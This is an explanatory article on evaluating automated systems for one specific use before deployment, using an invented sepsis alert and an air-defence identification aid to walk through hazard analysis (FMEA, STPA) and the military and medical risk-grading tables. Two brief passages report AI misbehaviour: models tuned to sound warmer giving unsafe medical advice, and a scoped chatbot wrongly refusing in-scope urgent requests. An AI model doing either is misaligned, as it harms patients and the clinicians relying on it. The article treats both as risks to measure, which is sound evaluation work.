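# Evaluating automated systems for a specific use before deployment in military, medical and other life-and-death settings

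## What a use-case evaluation is and why general tests do not replace it

A use-case evaluation determines whether an automated system is fit for a particular job before anyone relies on it. A use case is narrow: one system doing one task, with the users, the people or objects it is used on, and the conditions all specified. For example, a system might warn the ward nurses of one hospital about adult inpatients likely to develop sepsis, the body's runaway reaction to an infection, within six hours, using the vital signs and blood results in the hospital's electronic records. "Detecting sepsis" is too broad to be a use case because it doesn't specify the users, patients or conditions.

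Such evaluations matter most where a wrong output can kill, as in hospitals, air defence and driving. Normally one organisation, the developer, builds the system and another, the deployer (a hospital, an army, a taxi firm), uses it. The sepsis alert above is an invented example, as is a second one, an identification aid for an air-defence crew. The aid combines radar tracks, transponder signals and flight plans, and labels each approaching aircraft friendly, civilian, hostile or unknown. An officer then decides whether to fire.

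Safety engineers use the words "hazard" and "risk" in a narrow sense. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a loaded missile battery tracking an airliner that has been labelled "hostile". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The AI testing programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the word "risk" in much the same way.

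Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does the job its users need done. Suppose the sepsis alert's specification requires a warning within one minute of any blood result that pushes a patient's score over a set limit. Engineers could verify that in an afternoon with simulated results. The alert might still be useless because most of its warnings concern patients doctors are already treating, and only validation would reveal that. Validation also has to be done for a particular use. NIST takes its definition from the international quality standard ISO 9000, which defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

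Both invented systems are decision support, which means they inform or recommend while a person decides. An autonomous system takes the action itself, as a driving system does when it brakes. If the army connected the identification aid to a launcher and removed the officer, that would be a different use case and would need a new evaluation, even with the same software. The boundary can be unclear in practice, because an officer who has four seconds to object to a recommendation has little part in the decision.

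### The model, the system and the system in use

Testing an AI can mean testing the model, the system, or the system in use. The model is the trained program, which in the sepsis alert turns a few dozen measurements into a score. The system is the model plus everything built around it, including the link to the patient records, the score that triggers an alarm, and the message on the screen. The system in use also includes the people and the setting, such as a nurse with eight patients at three in the morning who sees the message and may or may not call a doctor.

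Testing a model alone does not show how it will behave in deployment. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as B = f(M, S, C), where deployed behaviour B depends on the model M, the scaffolding S (instructions, memory, tools, screen design) and the context C (users, task, oversight). An evaluator can infer B from M only if S and C stay fixed or make no difference. The paper's example is a model that answers clinicians' questions about drug interactions. One clinic passes each question straight to the model and shows the first reply. Another uses the same model in software that makes it ask for the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two deployments behave differently, but any test of the model alone would give both the same score.

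Safeguards do not carry over reliably between models either. In a small experiment using 180 transcripts from three leading models, Vishwarupe and colleagues added instructions meant to make a model's answers easier for users to check. The instructions raised one model's rating for checkability to the top of the scale but did not change another's.

NIST has tried the three kinds of test on chatbot applications with harmless tasks. Staff ran fixed prompts, had testers try to provoke failures (red teaming), and had other people use the applications in realistic settings (field testing). Each application got a risk score out of 10, where higher is worse. A meal planner's score fell from 6.30 on the fixed prompts to 2.80 in field testing, while the score of an application meant to discuss television series without giving away the plot rose from 2.29 to 4.29. The sizes of these gaps mean little,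 because this was a pilot and the scores rest partly on different questions for each kind of test. But one score still falls and the other still rises if only the trained annotators' ratings are counted, so no standard correction would turn a laboratory score into a field score.

### Where a general score stops being informative

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with known answers that anyone can use to score a model. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models and for finding out why a model fails. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, proposes a set of benchmarks but still calls it "absolutely critical" to evaluate a system on the important workflows of the setting where it will operate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses automated driving as its example, suggests asking what claim any measurement supports,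 under which conditions and on what assumptions. For a life-and-death use, a general score tends to fall short of this standard in four ways.

One reason is that data differ between hospitals. A developer may have tuned the sepsis alert on records from a large teaching hospital that repeats certain blood tests every few hours. At a small hospital that orders them once a day, the model would be working from older results. Averages can also hide poor performance within a single hospital. Suppose 90% of sepsis cases arise on general wards, where the alert catches 90% of them, and the other 10% arise on the cancer ward, where it catches 40%. The overall figure is 85%, even though the alert misses most cases on the cancer ward. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), an analysis of 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, lists this kind of concealment as a recurring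 fault of current evaluation.

Users differ even more than data. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some participants used one of three large language models (LLMs, programs trained on vast amounts of text that reply in text), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without the models.

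Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the relevant facts. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Tests with simulated participants did not predict the failures well either. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient has not said. Repeating the test with people would establish whether they are, which a higher exam score would not.

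Trained users can do far better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with an LLM picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. The two studies used different cases and tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison of laypeople with students. Even so, they give reason to specify who is making the diagnosis when claiming that LLMs help with it.

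A single accuracy figure also does not show how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. An alert that misses 40 of them and raises 10 false alarms is 95% accurate, and so is an alert that misses 10 and raises 40 false alarms. On a ward where a false alarm takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, the second alert is clearly better. The choice is much harder for the identification aid, because a false "hostile" can lead to an airliner being shot down and a false "civilian" can let a bomber through. How to weigh those two errors depends on what the crew is defending and how much civilian traffic there is, and the developer cannot settle either in advance.

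Time is the last of the four. A system has to answer soon enough to be useful, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives the example of a driving system that must spot hazards quickly as well as correctly. The person who acts on an output also needs time to check it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's targeting platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds. How long anyone had to examine a target depends on how many analysts shared the work, which testing the model cannot show. A reviewer without time to check has little protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

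A developer's general safety report does not fill these gaps. Developers of large models test them for dangerous capabilities and train them to refuse harmful requests, and a deployer has good reason to read the results. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour afterwards. The review cites an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. A supplier could make a similar change to a hospital's chatbot to make it more polite, long after the developer's safety report came out.

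### Accrediting uses instead of models

A former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military and intelligence services with analysis of satellite imagery, called for mission-specific testing in a 2026 opinion essay for The Cipher Brief, *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. The essay asks the Pentagon and developers to build a joint framework that scores a model statistically against the conditions of a particular mission. Models would then be approved for specific uses rather than given a blanket "safe for government" seal. The essay argues that the kind of mistake that is a nuisance in an office, such as an invented legal citation, is lethal in a theatre of war. It also proposes that general models coordinate work but leave the work itself to narrower tools, each tested and accredited for its one function.

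This goes further than the pilot that the agency itself launched in 2024 to accredit AI models for satellite imagery and related data (NGA, 2024). The pilot examines how soundly a programme develops and tests the models. That is useful to know about a supplier, but an air-defence crew could not learn from it whether the identification aid works on their radar.

The proposal seems right in its main point, though "accredit models for specific use cases" still focuses on the model. The reasoning of Vishwarupe and colleagues implies that an approval should specify the whole system, its users and its conditions, and lapse when any of them changes materially. The essay also overstates how far a model's quality makes it safe. In Bean and colleagues' study, people using the models were inaccurate even though the models were accurate on their own.

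The serious objection to use-case evaluations is that each one takes money, specialists and months, and a general-purpose model may have hundreds of uses in one army or hospital group. The methods are also immature. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", so many organisations would be starting more or less from scratch. People can also die during the wait who would have been saved by a working system. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which may choose badly if they act on thin evidence and leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence. The Pentagon has favoured speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, its January 2026 strategy requires adoption of the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and created a board that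 can waive testing requirements not set by statute. They welcome the removal of old barriers but think the deadline is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust and then bypass a system when nobody has established how it fails.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluating the sepsis alert at a given hospital takes six months. If the alert works there, it prevents one death a month, so six people die because of the delay. If it doesn't work, suppose it causes one extra death every two months by drawing nurses away from other patients, and nobody notices for five years because some patients with sepsis die in any case. Using the alert without evaluating it would then lead to 30 deaths. Assuming the evaluation gives the right answer, it is worth waiting for unless the hospital is already more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure that the alert works. That threshold would be lower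 if the evaluation took longer or if staff would notice the harm within weeks. If the evaluation took only three months, the threshold would rise to about 91%.

The objection therefore justifies matching the effort to the stakes, but not skipping evaluation where errors can kill people without anyone noticing. Deployers can also reuse much existing work. Model-level results still help to rule out weak candidates, and one hospital's test plan can be useful to another even where its results do not apply. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until 6 October, offers a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. Evaluators cannot foresee every failure, but they have fewer to anticipate when the use is narrow.

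The work runs in this order:

1. Define the use and find its hazards.
2. Grade the risk and set the evidence it calls for.
3. Test the system, from stored data to supervised live use.
4. Test the people together with the system.
5. Meet the rules of the sector.
6. Decide whether to deploy, and when to evaluate again.
7. Name the people who answer for what follows.

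## Defining the use and finding its hazards

Evaluators choose their test cases, pass marks and staff training to fit a written statement of the use, so a vague statement leaves all three undecided. Regulators call this statement the "intended use" or "intended purpose". The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) says in *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) that the performance claimed in the statement must be testable. If a developer could not run a trial or gather clinical evidence to show that the device performs as claimed, the statement is probably wrong.

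MHRA's example is software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In the vague version, the product monitors disease in "patients with diabetes" and alerts users when to refer them. In the improved version, trained optometrists use the software to help identify stage 1 retinopathy in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes, on a named make of scanner with named operating systems. The improved version also includes a promised sensitivity (the share of true cases the system flags) of at least 97% and specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged) of at least 88%. A researcher could design a trial from this version, but would have to guess the patients and users from the vague one.

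If a developer's statement of intended use does not specify the patients, MHRA assumes the widest possible group and expects evidence for all of it. Even a clear statement can fail if the evidence is for a different use. In an illustrative case from the same guidance, a firm wants family doctors to use its software to detect gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. But its ultrasound images come from specialists at one leading centre, and over 80% of the patients are women. The firm has to run a new study with family doctors and limit the product to ages 45 to 75, which delays it by two years.

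MHRA asks for a description of what the product does, the patients, the users and the environment. It has no separate heading for how long people have to act or what they do when the system is off, but the description of a system on which lives depend needs to cover both. The table applies a fuller list to the two invented examples. The hospital admits 20,000 adults a year to its general wards, and 5% of them (1,000) develop sepsis. A vague statement of its alert's purpose would be "helps clinical staff recognise sepsis early".

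| Element | Sepsis alert | Air-defence identification aid |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Warn of sepsis likely to begin within six hours | Label each radar track friendly, civilian, hostile or unknown |
| Users | Ward nurses trained on the alert | The officer commanding one battery |
| People or objects affected | Adults on general wards | Aircraft within 30 km |
| Operating conditions | Vital signs in the record every four hours, blood results at least daily | One radar model and software version, at most 40 tracks, speeds up to 900 km/h, no jamming |
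| What the output triggers | The nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor if the signs fit | The officer checks the label against other evidence, then fires, holds or asks for more information |
| Time to act | 30 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Fallback if the system is off | Nurses score patients by hand every four hours | The crew identifies aircraft by radio, transponder code and flight plan |
| Excluded uses | Children, intensive care, ruling sepsis out, allocating beds | Firing without the officer's decision, identifying small drones |

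Both statements still need minimum performance figures.

Operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the limits within which evaluators have tested the system and people may use it. Staff or software should be able to check each condition during use, because otherwise nobody will know when to switch to the fallback. For example, "at most 40 tracks" meets this requirement because the console can count tracks, but "normal radar conditions" is too vague to check.

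Evaluators also need to work out how much time the officer has to act. Suppose the radar picks up an aircraft at 30 km and the officer must decide before it comes within 18 km. At 900 km/h, the aircraft covers 250 metres a second, so it takes 48 seconds to fly that 12 km. If the aid takes up to eight seconds to produce a label, the officer has at least 40 seconds to check it.

### Starting from parts that fail

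Once evaluators have defined the use, they can look for its hazards. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest methods for doing this and the most common in some parts of medicine. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of 62 published analyses used it.

A team maps the work step by step and lists how each step could go wrong, with the cause and effect of each failure. As *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) describes, the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

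One step in the sepsis alert is the transfer of blood results from the laboratory. The laboratory might replace a machine and begin reporting one result in different units. The team could score this 8 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 9 for detection, a product of 144, because the alert would keep running on wrong numbers. A blank screen might score 6 × 3 × 1 = 18, since the nurse would notice it at once. The team would therefore address the unit change first, perhaps by adding a check that rejects implausible values.

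*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* has a similar pattern in its example for a medical AI. It scores a hardware failure at 5 and a faulty prediction from a non-robust model at 240, largely because the faulty prediction gets the worst possible score for detection.

Multiplying the scores can mislead, however, because a rare failure that kills (10 × 1 × 3) gets the same 30 points as a moderate one that happens slightly more often (5 × 2 × 3). Several teams in the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues also flagged every failure above a set severity, regardless of its total score. Cut-offs for "high risk" across the review ranged from 20 to 300, though not all teams used the same scales, so the totals are useful mainly for ranking failures within one analysis. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) note in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure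 Mode and Effects Analysis* that the method is also slow and depends heavily on the analysts' experience.

### Starting from unsafe actions

People can also come to harm when every part works as designed, so a search for broken components can miss hazards. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a US Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as the test plan required. The software's designers had programmed it to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

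The handbook's four-step method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation and works back to their causes.

The hospital first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death from treatable sepsis, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that a patient developing sepsis is not examined. Another is that nurses spend so long on alerts that other urgent patients wait. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, describing the state of the whole system in each, and avoiding the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem.

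The next step is to diagram who or what directs whom, and what information comes back. With a sepsis alert, a hospital committee sets the alarm threshold, the alert prompts the nurse, the nurse calls the doctor and the doctor orders treatment. Vital signs, blood results and notes flow the other way. The diagram can expose gaps, such as an alert that receives no information about diagnoses and so keeps issuing warnings about patients whom doctors are already treating for sepsis.

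The analysts then take each action in the diagram and consider four ways it could be unsafe:

- nobody provides it when it is needed
- someone or something provides it when it does harm
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

They write down the situation as well, because a warning is only unsafe in some circumstances.

Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about and write a requirement to prevent it. For human operators, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the usual causes as missing, late or unclear information, a wrong understanding of how the system behaves, and faulty instructions. For the sepsis alert, part of the result might look like this:

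| Unsafe action | How it could happen with nothing broken | Requirement to test |
|---|---|---|
| No warning while a patient is developing sepsis | The nurse has taken vital signs but will enter them after the round, so the score rests on old readings | The screen shows the age of the readings and asks for new ones after four hours |
| A warning for a patient without sepsis | A routine treatment changes the readings much as an infection would | No single routine treatment causes more than 5% of warnings |
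| A warning that comes too late | The model depends on a blood test that doctors order only when they already suspect sepsis | At least 70% of correct warnings precede the first note of suspected sepsis |
| The nurse dismisses a correct warning | Most earlier warnings on that shift were false | Nurses examine 95% of flagged patients within 30 minutes, in the third month as well as the first week |

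The percentages are invented, but hospitals have met most of these problems. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* found that alerts at a children's intensive care unit in Michigan fired more than twice as often as desirable, and often after staff had already identified severe sepsis. Routine respiratory therapy prompted about 15% of the alerts. Follow-up alerts kept coming if the nurse had not completed a form the way the software required, an example of an action that goes on too long. Late warnings matter because mortality rises by about 8% for each hour's delay in starting treatment, according to a figure cited in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*.

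Dismissed warnings are harder to deal with because reducing false alarms can mean missing more real cases. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports that an earlier alert at the same hospital had raised so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged from it. For its replacement, the hospital aimed for a sensitivity of 80%, with false alarms for about 7.2% of patients without sepsis. It chose a threshold that would limit alarm fatigue and got a sensitivity of 76%. At the invented hospital, the two targets would mean 800 correct warnings a year and about 1,370 false ones, assuming at most one warning per patient. Nearly two in three of the warnings nurses received would be false, even if the alert worked as intended.

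The same steps work for the identification aid. Suppose two aircraft cross on the radar and the software then attaches the "friendly" label to the wrong one. The label was right when the aid produced it, but the aid kept it too long. Or the label might change from "unknown" to "hostile" with five seconds left, too late for the officer to check it. The crew could require the aid to drop a label whenever tracks merge and to mark any label that changed in the last 15 seconds.

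### How far to trust the two methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA has found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They developed the method, so the claim needs independent support, which is mixed. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two comparisons on autonomous ships that favoured STPA, and one on automatic braking in cars that found advantages and disadvantages in every method tested. Results on cost from a pilot at Google are encouraging. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

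For a hospital or an air-defence crew, it seems sensible to use FMEA on data links and equipment, and STPA on everything that involves people or software decisions. STPA produces long lists and does not rank them, so someone then has to grade the findings, for instance with a risk matrix. One radiosurgery team in the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues used both methods and found 132 failure modes with FMEA, and 83 unsafe actions with 472 possible causes with STPA.

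STPA can be used on machine learning systems. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to three AI systems, including a sepsis warning system being developed in the Netherlands for premature babies. The same steps applied, but they needed adapting for models whose workings are opaque. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published article and a preliminary meeting with the developers, so it is better evidence that STPA can be used on such a system than that it finds every hazard.

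Requirements are only useful if someone can test them. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions in measurable terms for a program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. One was giving little or no fluid and no blood-pressure drug to a patient whose pressure is very low. In 984,269 recorded decision points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The program recommended 20,079, and 18,929 after the researchers retrained it with penalties for them, a reduction of only about 6%. The records may omit good reasons that doctors had for some of their choices.

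*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) includes the constraint that a clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system. The concern is right, but evaluators need a measure to test the constraint, such as the share of deliberately wrong outputs that clinicians catch.

### Language models with no fixed task

A general-purpose language model has neither the list of steps that FMEA needs nor the list of actions that STPA needs, because users can type anything and the reply can be anything from a definition to a dose. The US Food and Drug Administration acknowledged in an August 2026 discussion paper that such features make it harder to confine a product's intended use, according to Mondaq (2026), a legal news service.

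Conversations can also drift beyond the intended use. Suppose the hospital gives nurses a chatbot to explain sepsis alerts. A nurse asks what a raised lactate level means, then adds the patient's results, then asks whether it is safe to wait for the doctor. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, but by the end the chatbot is advising on treatment. Testing each question separately would miss this. Testers need to run whole conversations, with nurses as well as scripts, and record when the replies first became advice and what the nurse would do at the end.

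Restricting the inputs is the surest remedy. The hospital could replace the text box with a button that generates an explanation of the current alert from a fixed set of fields. Analysts could then list the possible outputs and apply STPA to them. This removes much of a language model's appeal, so a hospital may prefer to allow several tasks and evaluate each one. The MHRA takes the same approach to products with several functions. If one product predicts both sepsis and cardiac arrest, evidence for the sepsis function alone is not enough.

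The developer can also make the model refuse requests outside its scope. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that delegates at the February 2026 workshop wanted such technical limits because they considered disclaimers inadequate, but worried that strict limits would drive people to general chatbots without them. These are the delegates' opinions, not MHRA policy, but the worry is reasonable. Refusing a request that is within scope can also be a hazard, for example if a nurse urgently needs the answer. Testers should therefore count wrongful refusals as well as out-of-scope answers.

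### When use creeps beyond the statement

People can start using a system in ways nobody has evaluated, without anyone deciding to extend its use. MHRA uses the term "function creep" for one form of this, in which a developer adds features through updates until the evidence no longer matches the product. Users can also extend the use without any change to the software. A bed manager at the invented hospital might start using sepsis scores to decide who gets an intensive care bed. Night staff might take the absence of a warning as a sign that a patient is well, although nobody has tested whether the alert can rule sepsis out.

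Growing trust can have the same effect. The workshop delegates discussed TORTUS, which transcribes consultations and drafts the clinical notes. They feared that clinicians would stop checking the drafts as they saw how accurate the tool was. TORTUS would then be writing medical records unsupervised, although the hospital had evaluated it for drafting notes that a doctor would correct.

There are usually signs, such as access logs that show users from other wards or professions. Nurses may close warnings within seconds, too fast to have examined the patient, or doctors may sign drafts they used to edit. The score may turn up in referral letters or in minutes of staffing meetings. For products that the public uses, the MHRA workshop suggested watching customer reviews and asking outside clinicians to act as "smoke detectors", since lay users may not know what the developer validated.

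MHRA expects developers to document foreseeable misuse from the start, which gives a deployer a list of things to watch for. Once a new use appears, the deployer has to stop it or evaluate it. Under NHS guidance, a medical device developer that wants to adopt the new use must update the use statement and the evidence, and the body that approved the device may need to reassess it. In the bed manager's case, the hospital could remove the scores from the bed manager's screen. To keep them there, it would need a new use statement and a new hazard analysis covering the patient who loses the bed.

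## Grading the risk and setting the evidence required

A hazard analysis can list hundreds of hazards, and evaluators cannot test them all equally thoroughly. To divide their effort, they grade each hazard, software function or product, and a standard or regulator sets the minimum evidence for each grade. Some laws do the same with broader classes, such as "high-risk" AI in the European Union and "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. The identification aid and the sepsis alert fall under two more detailed schemes, one military and one medical.

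### The US military standard

US defence programmes look for hazards in weapons, vehicles and other equipment by following the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), incorporates a first set of changes. The changes that Hales (2023) lists in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* mainly add civilian harm to what a programme must consider, and none of them affects the grading tables.

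For most hazards, the standard combines severity with probability. A harm is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or cost $10 million or more. Critical harms include permanent partial disability and injuries that put at least three people in hospital. Marginal harms make someone miss at least a day of work, and Negligible harms are less severe. Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, and the combination gives a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

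Software needs a different approach because its probability of failure is so hard to estimate. Developers usually write a program for one application, so the failure records of other programs are a poor guide. The standard therefore replaces probability with the amount of control the software has:

1. **Autonomous:** it controls hazardous equipment, and nobody and nothing else can reliably step in to prevent harm.
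2. **Semi-autonomous:** it controls the equipment but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or it displays information on which an operator must act immediately.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** it issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. Either way, there are redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition.
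4. **Influential:** it supplies safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact:** it neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies information that matters for safety.

The control category and the severity together give an index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
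| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then determines the minimum work:

| Index | Analysis required | Testing required | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing | High |
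| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

Software with an index of 1 may be safe, but the programme must complete all the work in the top row to show that it is. If any of that work is missing, the programme manager must either fund it or ask someone with the authority to accept a High risk to do so.

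A wrong label from the identification aid could bring down an airliner, so the severity is Catastrophic whether the aid advises or fires. If it fires by itself and nobody can stop a launch in time, it belongs in category 1 and has an index of 1. An independent interlock with time to block the launch would move it to category 2, but the index would still be 1.

The version that advises an officer is harder to place, but the standard's wording points to category 3 and an index of 2. This is because information that could get people killed is "safety-critical", while category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses only for Marginal and Negligible harms. A supplier might still propose category 4, since the aid only supplies information. That would give an index of 3 and let the supplier skip the analysis of both design and code, instead of code alone.

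Category 3 also requires several independent safeguards, which the crew probably lacks. The officer can check a label against the transponder code, the flight plan and a radio call, but the aid has already used the first two to produce the label. If either is wrong, the officer may well repeat the aid's mistake. Only the radio call is independent, and a pilot may not answer within 40 seconds. Category 2 is therefore the closest fit, although it is worded for an operator who has a predetermined action to take. The index is 1, the same as for the version that fires by itself. Putting an officer in charge of firing reduces the required evidence only if the officer can check the label against information the aid did not use.

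The required work also suits conventional software better than machine learning. A trained model's behaviour depends on its training data, but the minimum tasks do not mention data. Reading the code would reveal little about why the aid mistakes a business jet for a fighter. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that nobody knows how black-box AI components will perform in untested scenarios. Nagy's US Navy presentation, *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (2022), sets out 14 tasks for AI across five stages.

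The standard also does not define how much testing counts as "in-depth". More generally, *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) points out that the standard barely defines the safeguards to use at each level of risk. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) has a more detailed table of tasks, which the buyer and the developer may adapt if both approve. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a working group has identified 62 gaps in the standard but, as of October 2024, had not yet recommended a new edition.

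### The medical software table

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a hardware device. It grades this software by the patient's condition and the use of the output, from category I (lowest impact) to category IV:

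| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A situation is critical if accurate or prompt action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. In a serious situation, a delay would not normally have such consequences, so users have a chance to notice a wrong recommendation. An output is classed as treating or diagnosing if it leads to immediate or near-term action. It is classed as driving clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, for instance by identifying early signs of disease, and as merely informing if it will not trigger action soon.

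Sepsis is life-threatening and progresses quickly, so the sepsis alert is used in a critical situation. It drives clinical management because it identifies early signs and a nurse then examines the patient. Together, these put it in category III. If the alert ordered antibiotics by itself, it would be treating patients and would move up to category IV. If it only added a score to the chart for doctors to read when they liked, it might drop to category II. Since the hospital expects the nurse to act within 30 minutes, it cannot claim that lower grade.

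The grade depends heavily on how the developer words the intended use. In one IMDRF example, software monitors elderly patients with several chronic conditions through wearable sensors and alerts carers to signs of respiratory infection. IMDRF puts it in category I, two grades below the sepsis alert, even though the patients are frail and a chest infection can lead to sepsis. Software intended for several situations must take the highest category that applies, which limits how far a developer can understate the risk.

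IMDRF offered the table as a common vocabulary, not a regulatory classification, so regulators decide how much evidence each category needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on the categories in its guidance on clinical evaluation, *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), and has since proposed its own two-axis scheme.

IMDRF has published a newer document, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). According to IMDRF (2024), it adds to the 2014 concepts a general strategy for working out a product's risks from a full description of the software. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the draft did not follow the 2014 approach. The draft emphasised that software often harms patients indirectly, by giving users wrong information. According to RAPS (2025), which reports on medical regulation, IMDRF does not intend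 the final version to be used as a checklist and expects developers to revisit the risks as the software changes.

The newer approach should be better at finding the hazards of a particular product, but a hospital cannot use it to look up a grade, so the 2014 table remains useful. The FDA still had the table on its website in July 2026, and the industry association APACMed (2025) refers to the 2014 document for risk categories and the 2025 one for software-specific risk.

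### How much a human decision is worth

Both schemes can lower the grade when a person makes the decision. This has some logic, because a system that acts physically without human control shifts responsibility for safety from its user to its designers and testers, as the Department of Defense guidebook observes. But the lower grade is justified only if the person catches errors. Suppose the aid wrongly labels one civilian aircraft in 1,000 "hostile". If the officer catches nine in ten of these errors and fires on the rest, the battery will fire on one civilian aircraft in 10,000. If the officer catches none, it will fire on one in 1,000, the same as if the aid fired by itself.

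Neither table requires programmes to measure how many errors people catch before assigning the lower grade. MIL-STD-882E does require programmes to validate their safeguards, but the control category depends on the system's design. An appendix of non-mandatory guidance treats a human action as equivalent to an engineered interlock. If a software defect leaves one interlock or human action to prevent a catastrophe, the risk is Serious, and if it leaves two, Medium. Yet the standard ranks procedures and training last among safeguards, along with signs and protective equipment, and advises against relying on these alone for catastrophic hazards. The 2025 guidebook also describes the department's models and measures of how people work with autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

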